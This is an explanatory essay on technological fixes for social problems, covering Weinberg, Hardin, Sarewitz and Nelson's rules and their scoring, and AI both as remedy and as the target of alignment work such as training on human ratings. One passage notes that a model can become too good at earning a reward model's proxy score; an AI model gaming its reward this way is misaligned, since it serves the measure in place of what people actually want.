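# Technological fixes for social and ethical problems, and their limits with advanced AI

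## What a technological fix is, and what makes a problem one of values

A technological fix is a device or technique that removes or eases a social problem without first changing what people value or how they choose to behave. For instance, a car that cushions a crash protects reckless drivers even if they don't start driving more carefully. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term in 1965 to recommend such fixes. Over the following decades it became an insult, because critics held that engineers who avoid the human part of a problem usually fail to solve it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. Companies and researchers now offer AI systems as remedies for loneliness, political hostility and moral doubt, and are also looking for techniques to give those systems good values. How much any such remedy can achieve depends a good deal on whether people agree about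 what a good outcome would be.

### Weinberg's argument

Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American reactor research. By the mid-1960s the federal government was turning its attention from reactors and rockets to poverty, race relations and decaying cities, and he wanted the national laboratories to help. Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), which began as a speech to University of Chicago alumni, makes that case. Seven periodicals printed it within about a year.

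Weinberg argued that social problems are harder to solve than technical ones. A social problem exists, he held, because many people behave in a way that society finds unacceptable, so solving it means persuading them one by one, for example to have fewer children or to drive more carefully. People are slow to give up a pleasure today for a common good years away, and law, moral education and the other tools of what he called "social engineering" are slow too. A technical problem requires decisions from far fewer people. Once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Engineers can also judge fairly easily whether a reactor will work, whereas nobody can say for certain when a city has been renewed or its air is clean enough.

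So Weinberg proposed looking for ways to turn social problems into technical ones. A fix in his sense could either remove the social problem with no change in attitudes or alter the problem enough to make it easier to resolve. The second is a much weaker standard, and several of his own examples meet only that one.

The intra-uterine device, a contraceptive that stays in place once a doctor has fitted it, is an example of a technological fix. A woman who uses it decides once to avoid pregnancy, while a woman on the pill has to act on that wish every day, and a short lapse can undo months of effort. Weinberg acknowledged that the problem remained partly social, because women still had to accept the device, and it dealt with only part of the difficulty where a husband's standing depended on how many children he had.

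Weinberg's more provocative example was the hydrogen bomb. Christian teaching had asked people to live in peace by becoming good, which Weinberg observed had never worked very well. The bomb made large-scale war suicidal without changing human character. But it is an odd example if fixes are judged, as he judged them, by how few decisions they require, because peace under the bomb depends on a few leaders repeatedly choosing restraint for as long as the weapons exist. Weinberg himself worried about irresponsible leaders.

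Weinberg also proposed a technological fix for Southern California's water shortage. A social engineer would have told people to use less water or to stay in the Midwest, and earlier engineers had built aqueducts that took water from other people. Weinberg wanted nuclear-powered plants to desalinate seawater, so that no one would lose their share. He hoped the cost would eventually fall below ten cents per thousand gallons, and he expected huge plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He later expanded the idea into a larger plan for nuclear-powered farming and industry, which the Johnson administration did not pursue.

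He was more open about the limits of technological fixes than his later reputation suggests. He wrote that they tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. In physics, a metastable state is one that holds only until something disturbs it. In his view, technology would never replace social engineering, and sooner or later a country needs something like the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. But technology could give the social engineer a wider choice of measures and, above all, time.

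Technological fixes were proposed from the start as a way to buy time. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, by the historian Sean Johnston (2018), traces the idea to letters that Weinberg wrote in August 1965, days after riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles. Riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, so Weinberg suggested air conditioners for slum housing, at about $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He wanted a cheap way to make riots less likely until "more profound social changes" could improve matters permanently. But in a letter to Emmanuel Mesthene, who ran a Harvard programme on technology and society, he also asked whether every social problem might have a cheap fix that would make the underlying human conflict irrelevant. These two claims need different evidence, because a fix that buys time succeeds only if somebody uses that time, while a fix that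 makes the conflict irrelevant has to solve the problem on its own.

### Fixes and solutionism

Weinberg named the technological fix, but a clear example predates the name. Early streetcars had open platforms and running boards, and passengers who crowded onto them fell off and got hurt. Howard Scott, who campaigned for government by engineers, often pointed out that laws, policing and public education had failed to stop the crowding. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, quotes what Scott told a newspaper in 1921: "The engineers solved it easily. They built cars that didn't have platforms." The new cars had retracting steps and doors that closed, which kept passengers from falling without requiring them to be more patient.

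The closed door is a "techno-fix" as Sætra and Selinger (2024) define the term in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*. A techno-fix is a technological remedy for a social problem that makes only slight use of political power or economic incentives to change what individuals do, and that works without any change in social norms. Their modern examples include electric cars, which cut emissions while people go on driving as before, and robots that allow today's system of eldercare to continue with too few human carers. They keep the definition neutral because critics mostly use "techno-fix" for a quick, cheap remedy that creates more problems than it solves, and using the word that way would condemn a proposal before anyone had examined it.

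Technological solutionism is the habit of recasting situations as problems that an available technology can solve. Evgeny Morozov popularized the term in 2013 as a criticism of Silicon Valley. In the early years of social media, for example, enthusiasts presented Facebook as a cure for prejudice between peoples, which treated old hatreds as the result of slow communication. Weinberg had noticed the same tendency decades earlier, apparently without alarm. He doubted that people would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not already been available as a solution.

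Sætra and Selinger instead distinguish techno-fixes from techno-solutionism by how much change people intend. A techno-fix preserves existing habits and norms. Techno-solutionism, on their account, is an optimistic approach that uses technology to build a different society, including different habits and norms. That makes it a kind of social engineering, which Weinberg hoped to avoid. For example, a robot that keeps existing care homes running is a techno-fix, while handing a country's economic policy to computers would be techno-solutionism.

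Sætra and Selinger's contrast between technological fixes and solutionism helps when the question is how much a proposal would change. But it leaves out Morozov's complaint, which was about how the proposer came to see a problem in the first place. That habit of seeing problems can produce a trivial app as easily as a grand plan, and Sætra and Selinger concede that some of Morozov's own examples could just as well be called techno-fixes. It seems better to use the two terms for different things. A technological fix is a remedy, which may work or fail. Solutionism, in the critical sense, is a way of arriving at remedies, and signs of it are a reason to check the diagnosis, though the remedy could still be a good one.

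### Means problems and value problems

Weinberg defined a social problem as behaviour that society finds unacceptable, taking for granted that somebody had settled what is acceptable. This did no harm in the streetcar example, since nobody wanted passengers to fall. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) argued that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are technical, "capable of being settled by experts or machines". He thought political questions arise when people disagree about ends. Anyone who expects technology to turn all moral and political problems into technical ones must, in his view, also expect some enormous event, such as a final triumph of reason, to end that disagreement first.

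In a means problem, people agree on the outcome they want and only have to find out how to get it. A dripping kitchen tap is a means problem because everyone in the house wants it to stop. In a value problem, people disagree, or are unsure, about what would count as a good outcome. Suppose a frail man of 85 wants to go on living alone, and his daughter wants him in a care home. They may accept the same facts, including how likely he is to fall, and still disagree because she puts his safety first and he puts his independence first. One person can also face a value problem alone, as the daughter would if she were unsure which of the two matters more.

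In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the policy scholar Roger Pielke offers a way to tell such cases apart. He imagines about fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is approaching and must decide whether to shelter in the basement. Information about when, where, and how hard the storm will strike helps them decide. He then imagines the same people deciding whether their community should permit abortion. Pielke argues that no amount of new knowledge would reconcile the two sides.

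A reviewer of Pielke's book objected in American Scientist (2008) that the line between the two kinds of problem can move. Burning carbon fuels once looked like a lifestyle choice, but climate science has made it look like harm to others. A new technique can also remove the reason for a dispute. Biologists had recently learned to reprogram cells, and the reviewer thought this might defuse the fight over embryonic stem cells by replacing a contested method with a morally neutral one, without anyone having to change their mind about the moral standing of an embryo.

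In Weinberg's favour, a fix can sometimes end a conflict over values without resolving it. He meant desalination to work this way. With enough water for everyone, Californians would never have to decide whether a green lawn is a waste. But such a fix requires a substitute that both sides can accept, and there may not be one. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Weinberg had met in California in 1966, soon argued that some problems have no technical solution.

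Most real problems are partly technical and partly about values. A sensor that detects a fall within seconds would address part of the daughter's worry, and it might narrow the disagreement by reducing the risk. It would not settle how much risk her father may choose to run, and if it used a camera, it would raise a new question about privacy. The Watts problem was also mixed. If the aim was fewer riots the next summer, air conditioning might have helped, and someone could have measured whether it did. But the riots had followed the rough treatment of a Black motorist by the police. Residents who were angry about that might not have considered a quiet summer a success if the police hadn't changed, even if the mayor did.

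### AI as the remedy and as the thing in need of one

AI comes into this subject in two ways, one of which is as the remedy. A companion chatbot talks with a lonely person at any hour, without neighbours having to visit more often. A mediator system drafts a statement that both sides of a dispute might accept, based on what each has written. A moral adviser answers people who ask what they ought to do. Each could count as a technological fix, but some resemble the streetcar door more closely than others. Nearly everyone wants less loneliness, even if they disagree about whether a conversation with a machine is company. A moral adviser often has no agreed goal to start from, because the person is asking which goal to have.

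Many such products run on language models. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeating that prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of millions or billions of internal connections whenever the predictions are wrong; programmers do not write the model's rules by hand. For general-purpose models, this first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

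The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a model at this stage the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and that 2009 began on a Thursday. A different model that has had further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

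Much of that further training serves the second role of AI, in which the system itself needs fixing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the work of making an AI system pursue its intended goals or values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that designers can build a much richer set of values into such a system than into a hammer or a pencil. It also separates the question of how a system can technically acquire values from the question of which values it should have, given that people hold competing views. In the terms used above, the first is mostly a means problem and the second is a value problem.

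The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on human ratings. It has three steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses, until it reliably answers a question instead of merely continuing it.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. From these choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
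3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second model is used because human ratings are "costly, slow, and inconsistent", as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and training needs a great many of them. In the usual formula, if *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73 people in 100 would choose it. Training the reward model adjusts its scores so that these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

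The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the thing people care about. Lambert acknowledges this and warns that a model can become too good at earning the score. He also describes human ratings as only one part of current practice. For mathematics and computer code, developers increasingly use a program to check whether the answer is right or the code runs, and reward the model accordingly. Human ratings are useful where no such check exists. Lambert compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day, one brisk and one sympathetic. Neither is the correct answer, so a developer who wants the model to favour one of them needs a source for that preference.

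A written statement of values is one way to define good behaviour for an AI model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a new one in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so that the company does not rely on human feedback alone. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours judgement over strict rules. It defines good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, and explicitly rejects a fixed list of correct values. Anthropic's announcement added that the company wants Claude to act well amid moral uncertainty and disagreement. Anthropic still had to decide what care and wisdom look like in an answer, and people who disagree about right and wrong will often disagree about that too.

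## Deciding whether a technique can solve the problem

Anyone judging a proposed fix can first ask whether any technique could solve the problem. The ecologist Garrett Hardin thought that writers in scientific journals almost always assumed that one could. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) defines a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and demands "little or nothing in the way of change in human values". This is close to the definition of a technological fix, except that Weinberg also counted devices that only make a problem easier to resolve.

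### Problems with no technical solution

Hardin's simplest example of a problem with no technical solution is how to win at tick-tack-toe against an opponent who understands the game perfectly. A player could hit the opponent over the head or falsify the records, but that would change what "winning" means. People who sell fixes can also change the goal, though less obviously. For example, a company might promise to end loneliness and then report how many minutes a day its customers spend chatting with its software.

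Hardin took the idea from *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, an article by Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York (1964). Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had run the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research. They pointed out that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while American security had shrunk. A Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s and tens of millions by the late 1950s. By 1964 the figure was around 100 million, and the Soviet Union was in a worse position.

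They argued that better defences would not help, partly because a defence against nuclear missiles would have to stop a much larger share of an attack than earlier air defences did. The defenders won the Battle of Britain by stopping no more than a tenth of the attacking force, because at that rate a German bomber and its crew delivered only about ten loads of bombs on average. But one thermonuclear warhead is enough to destroy a target, and an attacker could easily have ten times as many missiles as important targets, so a defence that stopped nine missiles in ten would still fail.

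Defenders also had to wait until they knew what they faced. In the 1950s the United States began building Sage, a network of radars, computers and interceptors to stop bombers. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union also had missiles, which could knock out Sage's control centres and let the bombers through. The Pentagon then developed Nike-Zeus to shoot down incoming warheads, but abandoned it after weapons designers came up with decoys and multiple warheads that would overwhelm it. Wiesner and York observed that research on defence was turning out to be the best way to encourage such countermeasures.

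Wiesner and York concluded that the dilemma of the nuclear arms race had "no technical solution" and that looking for one only in science and technology would make matters worse. They put their hope in agreements, beginning with the treaty that had recently banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space. Their view is in tension with Weinberg's praise of the hydrogen bomb as a fix for war, though they accepted that the fear of retaliation could deter an attack. They denied that further inventions would make either country safer, because its rival would respond to each one.

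Hardin's main case was population. He wrote that most people who worried about it wanted to avoid the evils of overpopulation without giving up any of their privileges, and hoped to do so through new strains of wheat or farming the seas. He replied that population growth has to stop eventually in a finite world, and he used a shared pasture to explain why individuals would not stop it by themselves. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage.

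Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears a tenth of that damage, 0.2, and so gains 0.8 overall. But if all ten add a cow, each earns 1 and loses 2. Faster-growing grass would only postpone this loss. Hardin's remedies for such cases were private property, coercive laws and taxes.

These problems can arise even when everyone agrees about what is good. No herdsman wants a bare field, and neither government wanted nuclear war. The difficulty is that the sensible choice for each depends on what the others do. In the terms used earlier, these are means problems, but the means are rules and agreements. A device can help people keep to a rule, as a fence does on a pasture, but they still have to agree on the rule.

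Hardin's article also raises a real question of values, which is how large a population ought to be. He noted that one person's idea of a good life includes wilderness and another's includes ski lodges for thousands. He thought people already weigh such goods against each other without noticing, and begin to argue when someone makes the weighting explicit.

Hardin's verdict on population has held up poorly. He thought family size should not be left to the family alone. Birth rates have since fallen below replacement in most rich countries, largely without coercion, through some mixture of contraception, schooling and changes in what parents want. This was not a purely technical solution, because it depended partly on parents wanting fewer children. But it shows that a problem with no technical solution can sometimes be solved without force.

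### Problems with no agreed test of success

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science developed to solve. They meant, among other things, that nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively. For example, one city official may see homelessness as a shortage of cheap flats, while another sees untreated addiction and a third sees low wages. Each description favours a particular remedy, so the city makes much of its decision when it chooses how to describe the problem.

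People also disagree about how to tell whether a policy has worked. Rittel and Webber argued that a society with many outlooks has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy can't be correct or false the way the answer to a sum can. They thought it made no sense to talk of an optimal solution "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

Governments often make a problem tame by decreeing what counts as success, even though people still disagree about it. A city council could announce that its homelessness policy will have succeeded if half as many people sleep on the street next winter. Analysts could then compare hostels with rent subsidies and say which does better by that measure. But the council could also meet the target by handing out bus tickets to other towns, and residents who cared about where people ended up would be right to object.

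Many social problems have parts on which nearly everyone agrees. People who disagree bitterly about the causes of poverty still want poor children to have clean drinking water. Rittel and Webber's belief that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail therefore seems too strong. It is more useful to ask which parts of a problem are wicked, in their sense, than to label the whole problem.

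Peter Hershock, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, similarly distinguishes problems from predicaments. In his account, people face a predicament when they become aware of conflicts among their own values, aims and interests. Hershock (2020) argues in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* that a predicament can be resolved but not solved. Resolving it takes clarity about the conflict and a commitment to new values, intentions and actions. Richard and Hershock (2022) argue in *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* that a predicament can't be solved because the conflict prevents people from defining what would count as a solution. Hershock also believes AI will intensify such conflicts.

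The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay that draws on Hershock's work, uses cars to show the difference between a problem and a predicament. Cutting cars' carbon emissions is a problem with a goal that can be defined in advance, and electric cars are an effective way to meet it. Climate change as a whole is a predicament because dealing with it means rearranging economic, environmental, political and cultural values. These values can conflict even within one person, such as a traveller who wants both a stable climate and cheap flights.

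Before a trial starts, its sponsors can therefore write down what result would count as success and ask the people affected whether they accept it. If they don't, a better device is unlikely to settle the matter. But people sometimes reject a test because they expect to fail it, as a tobacco company might reject any measure of lung disease. Their objection is then better evidence of their interests than of what is good.

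### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a technique may not reach it. In the 1970s the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not improve life in its ghettos. Yaqub (2015) found the question as troubling as ever nearly forty years later. Part of the variation is political, but some kinds of know-how also advance much faster than others. In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, published three rules in the journal Nature for telling where a technological fix is likely to work. In the summary by ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the rules are:

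1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

A technical core is a procedure or product that works much the same way wherever people use it, so what researchers learn in one place helps everywhere else.

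Sarewitz and Nelson use vaccination as their example of a successful technological fix. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing a disease, so it works reliably even in what they call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A nurse can give one without understanding immunology or being inspiring. The benefit is also hard to dispute, which helps doctors, parents, schools, insurers, manufacturers and regulators coordinate, although they have little else in common. Finally, vaccination has had a standard core for more than two centuries, which researchers have kept improving. That core came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, before anyone had a theory of why it worked.

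People have objected to vaccines on moral and practical grounds from the beginning. Sarewitz and Nelson reply that these objections have not stopped the technology from advancing, partly because improved vaccines resolved many doubts about safety and effectiveness. But a vaccine can keep measles from spreading only if nearly everyone takes it, and outbreaks have returned in parts of the United States where fewer parents vaccinate their children. The rules are mainly for judging where research will bring rapid progress, not whether the public will accept the result.

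The success of vaccination in general also doesn't show that any particular vaccine will work. Researchers spent decades looking for an HIV vaccine without finding one that worked well enough to use. They had no good animal model of the disease and could not deliberately infect volunteers, so they learned less from each failure than they might have.

Teaching children to read contrasts with vaccination. Researchers have studied it at length and produced many methods, but Sarewitz and Nelson found that none had achieved lasting or widespread dominance. Nor did they find compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective, even over a century. *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill's summary of their article, explains that the best approach depends heavily on context, whereas vaccines work everywhere. A vaccine contains what makes it work, but the success of a reading method depends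 on a teacher noticing why one child is stuck and another is bored, and on training, incentives and how the school is run.

Nelson's lecture slides *The uneven evolution of human know how* describe education as a technology with a weak core. He noted that strict routines often worsen performance in work that calls for skill and dedication. Some reading researchers would call this too gloomy, since there is good evidence for systematically teaching children which letters stand for which sounds. Even so, a school that adopts this method can't expect the same result in every classroom.

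Agreement on a goal does not guarantee that a technique can achieve it. Almost every parent and politician wants children to read, so teaching reading is about as close as education gets to a problem only of means, yet there is still no teaching method that works as reliably as a vaccine.

### Turning the rules into scores

In practice, few technologies completely satisfy or completely fail the Sarewitz-Nelson rules, and experts disagree about how close they come. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) proposed a way to combine their opinions. Experts score a technology on each of the three rules, from 0 (doesn't satisfy it at all) to 1 (satisfies it completely). A function then turns the three scores into one number, also between 0 and 1, for how promising the technology is.

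Almudi and colleagues require the function to meet five conditions:

- Three zeros give 0, and three ones give 1.
- A higher score on one rule never lowers the result.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A zero on any rule makes the whole result zero.
- A perfect score on one rule leaves the result to depend on the other two.

The fourth condition is a veto, so the scores can't be averaged. A technology with scores of 1, 1 and 0 would have a respectable average of 0.67 despite lacking something essential, whereas multiplying the scores gives 0.

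Their own formula adjusts each score for the decision-maker's temperament, then multiplies the adjusted scores. For a cautious person, each score *p* becomes 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which lowers low scores and raises high ones. An eager person, perhaps one facing an urgent problem, gives more credit for early signs of promise, so *p* becomes (1 − e^−*p*) / (1 − e^−1). If the three scores are weighted equally, the result is the cube root of the product of the adjusted scores. The decision-maker then pursues every technology that scores above some threshold, because pursuing only the highest-scoring one would be rash when so much is uncertain.

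Simply multiplying the scores keeps the veto and is easier to follow. The scores below are illustrative guesses for a measles vaccine, a new reading method and an AI mediator that drafts joint statements for the two sides of a political dispute. The threshold is 0.5, the value Almudi and colleagues use in their examples.

| Proposal | Cause and effect | Agreed test of success | Standard core | Product |
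|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Reading method | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| AI mediator, both sides accept the test | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| AI mediator, many people dispute the test | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| AI mediator, no shared test at all | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

Suppose a town is arguing about whether to open a hostel for refugees, and both sides agree that success means a statement most of them would sign. The mediator does fairly well here, passing with a score of 0.57. It produces the statement directly, and the organisers can count signatures, which is roughly how researchers have tested such systems. The same software can also serve the next town.

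Now suppose that many residents reject that test. Some believe that refugees have a right to shelter, so a compromise that halves the number of beds is a failure however many people sign it. Others think that the town has a right to refuse and that signing anything would give up that right. The software and its statements are the same, but the product drops to 0.13. If the other two scores stay the same, the score for the agreed test must be about 0.8 to keep the product above the threshold.

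Even 0.13 may be too high, because the scores are not really independent. Software that writes a statement directly affects whether a statement exists, but its effect on whether the town treats refugees justly, or whether neighbours are still speaking a year later, is much less certain. If one of those becomes the test of success, the score for cause and effect should also fall. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.4 reduces the product to 0.07.

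The choice of formula can also change the decision. Under Almudi and colleagues' adjustments, the mediator with the disputed test scores 0.43 with a cautious decider and 0.60 with an eager one. With the threshold at 0.5, two officials could accept the same expert scores and make opposite decisions. They would disagree about how much risk of failure to tolerate, which is partly a question of values.

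### What a pass or a fail is worth

Almudi and colleagues conclude that satisfying the rules is neither sufficient nor necessary for technological progress. Invention is too unpredictable for any set of conditions to guarantee progress, and some important inventions broke the rules. When Alessandro Volta made the first electric battery, he had no body of theory to guide him and no standard core to improve, and his first results came partly by accident.

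The first vaccine would also have done badly on the rule that vaccines now pass so easily, because vaccination had no standard core until someone had vaccinated people. The rules therefore favour improving technologies that already work over discovering new ones. Volta's battery succeeded after doing very badly on two rules, which suggests that the veto is too strict. A zero should mean "unlikely on present knowledge", because a decider who treats it as "impossible" will sometimes reject a technology that would have worked.

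The rules have a mixed record as forecasts. Almudi and colleagues first applied their formula to nineteenth-century dyes, where synthetic dyes scored 0.90 and natural ones 0.18 for a cautious decider. That matches what happened, but they chose the scores knowing which dyes had won. Their second case, large-scale storage of electricity, was still open when they wrote, which makes it a fairer test. Of five options, batteries came out best for both kinds of decider, though a cautious one would have given them exactly 0.5. They thought it physically unfeasible for batteries to do the job on the scale required, and doubted that any of the five would solve the problem within a reasonable time. The ranking held up well, but they were too pessimistic about batteries. Large installations have since become an ordinary part of the grid in places such as California.

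Sarewitz and Nelson also made a riskier forecast. Hill reports that they applied their rules to climate change and recommended concentrating research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, ahead of low-carbon energy. Such machines act directly on the gas, whatever people keep burning. But solar panels have become far cheaper since then, while air capture still removes only a tiny fraction of the world's yearly emissions. Solar panels were also a standard product with measurable results, so someone else applying the same rules might have backed them.

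Given this record, the total score probably matters less than which rule a proposal fails. If a reading method has a weak technical core, more research might find a better one. If nobody knows whether a companion chatbot reduces loneliness or just passes the time, a good trial could help. But engineers can't fix a test of success that the people affected reject. Those people have to agree on another test or admit that they want different things. An AI mediator might help them see that more clearly, which is part of what Hershock means by resolving a predicament, but they would still have to make the commitment themselves.

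The rules also help guard against exaggerated promises. Sarewitz said that when a project doesn't satisfy them, its sponsors should describe it as exploration that could succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. A company could reasonably keep developing a mediator that scores 0.13, but it would find it harder to justify telling a divided town that the software will end the argument.

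But a high score is no evidence that a fix is desirable. If every teenager in a city had to wear a tracking bracelet, shoplifting would probably fall. The bracelets would directly raise the chance of getting caught, shops could count the thefts, and reliable trackers already exist. Parents might accept all of this and still not want their children tracked.

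## Testing a proposed fix against the main objections

Critics have made the same five objections to technological fixes since the 1960s. Suppose a city makes every teenager wear a tracking bracelet to reduce shoplifting. Critics could object that the bracelets don't address why teenagers steal, and that thieves will take the bus to the next town. The city may have started out worried about struggling shops and ended up counting thefts because thefts are what bracelets affect. It didn't consult the teenagers. And a girl who leaves a lipstick on the shelf only because the tracker would give her away has not become honest. Any of these objections can be reason enough to reject a fix, but more often they show what its sponsors would have to do first.

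### Treating the symptoms

A familiar objection is that a fix does not solve a social problem because it leaves the causes in place, so the problem will return or take another form.

Weinberg's plan to air-condition the slums after the Watts riots is an obvious target for these objections. Johnston quotes a letter in which Weinberg told President Johnson's science adviser that air conditioning plus television was "almost a sure-fire bet", since it dealt with one root of the trouble, "personal discomfort". His evidence was a correlation someone had shown him between hot weather and riots in India. The weather does seem to matter. In 1979 the psychologists Merrill Carlsmith and Craig Anderson reported that American riots became more likely as the temperature rose. The Watts riots killed 34 people and did about $40 million of damage, roughly the price of the air conditioners, so preventing one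 more riot of that size would have paid for them.

But air conditioning would not have addressed what people were angry about. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to study the riots of 1967, found that Black residents' strongest grievances were police practices, unemployment and bad housing. In April 1992, well before the summer heat, Los Angeles had an even deadlier riot after a jury failed to convict the policemen who had beaten Rodney King, another Black motorist.

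The objection therefore holds against anyone who expected air conditioners to end the conflict, but it is weaker against Weinberg's more modest claim that they would buy time. To show that buying time would have been a mistake, a critic would also have to show either that a better remedy was available or that calmer summers would have made the city less likely to reform its police.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni wrote in 1968 that society often has to choose between treating symptoms and "no treatment at all", as Newberry recounts in the encyclopedia article *Technological Fix*. Sætra and Selinger similarly argue that people who reject all technological fixes forget how hard it is to change behaviour quickly and underrate what a new technology might do.

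In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change*, Etzioni and Remp (1973) reviewed evaluations of four such remedies: methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for drunk driving and gun control for crime. Critics said that these shortcuts dealt only with symptoms, so Etzioni and Remp also reviewed the main alternatives. They considered only measures that a society could adopt without huge new resources, total planning, psychotherapy or a revolution. They concluded cautiously that technology may be the answer to problems like these.

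Methadone has since become the best test of that conclusion. It is an opioid, like heroin, but a dose can last more than a day and prevents withdrawal without the same high. A patient can hold a job instead of looking for heroin every few hours, but still depends on an opioid. Dorothy Nelkin argued in a 1973 book that methadone had a tenuous future as a chemical fix for addiction, as Points' *Intolerable Normalcies* recounts.

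Doctors still prescribe methadone half a century later. *Mortality Risk During and After Opioid Substitution Treatment* (Sordo et al., 2017) pooled studies of more than 120,000 methadone patients. About 11 in 1,000 died per year during treatment, compared with 36 in 1,000 after leaving it. People who leave may differ from people who stay, but the gap is large, and methadone has kept many people alive. It has not cured their addiction, though. Early evaluations of American programmes found less drug use and crime during treatment but little improvement in employment, and around two in five patients dropped out within a year.

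The breath analyser shows how a shortcut can lose its effect. Britain introduced roadside tests in October 1967, and casualties fell sharply at the hours when people drive home from pubs. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that much of this gain disappeared within a few years, as drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone. The device still worked, but it deterred only drivers who expected to be tested.

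Changing people's behaviour also doesn't always get closer to the cause of a problem than a device or a drug does, though critics sometimes assume it does. Hight and Norbisrath (2021), in *The social nature of technology fixes*, make this assumption about childhood epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a third of patients, and some of those children do well on a ketogenic diet, which is high in fat and very low in carbohydrate. In the results they quote, 10–15% of children who started the diet had no seizures a year later and about 30% had at least 90% fewer, though 40–50% gave up within six months. Hight and Norbisrath suggest that a new drug might leave an underlying dietary problem untouched. But the diet is a treatment too, and harder to follow than a drug. It can stop seizures even if bad eating did not cause them.

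The objection is more serious when the symptom is also a warning. Wine has become stronger over the past thirty years, partly because warmer weather puts more sugar in the grapes, and researchers in a European project have tried to develop a yeast that makes less alcohol from that sugar. Philosophers attached to the project worried that if the yeast worked well, people would drink the same Spanish wine as before and notice nothing about the climate. Artificial snow hides less, because a skier on a white strip between green hills can hardly miss the warming. The philosophers were willing to keep the yeast, but they wanted producers to tell customers why it was needed.

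A quiet summer in Watts could have had the same effect as the yeast. Even if the air conditioners had worked, they would have done harm if the mayor had taken the quiet as a sign that nothing was wrong. To use them honestly, the city would have had to keep publishing complaints against the police and give someone the job of acting on those complaints, with the money to do it.

### Moving the problem or creating a new one

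Another argument is that a device powerful enough to change a social problem will have other effects too. Many past fixes moved the problem somewhere else or caused new ones about as bad, so, the argument goes, people should expect the next fix to leave them no better off.

Hight and Norbisrath describe a copper smelter in Montana that fits the argument well. Within months of its opening in 1902, nearby farmers complained that their cattle were dying, and autopsies showed arsenic poisoning. In 1923 the Anaconda company began using an electrostatic precipitator, which gives dust an electric charge so that it sticks to a collector instead of going up the chimney. Arsenic emissions fell to about a third of their previous level, but about 25 tons a day still went into the air. The company sold the captured arsenic to makers of insecticide, which farmers in the South put on their fields. When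 the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic dust remained on the site, and in 1987 the federal government had to move everyone out of the nearby village of Mill Creek.

The precipitator helped people who breathed the valley's air, but it looks like a complete success only if one measures the chimney's emissions and ignores the fields and the dust heap.

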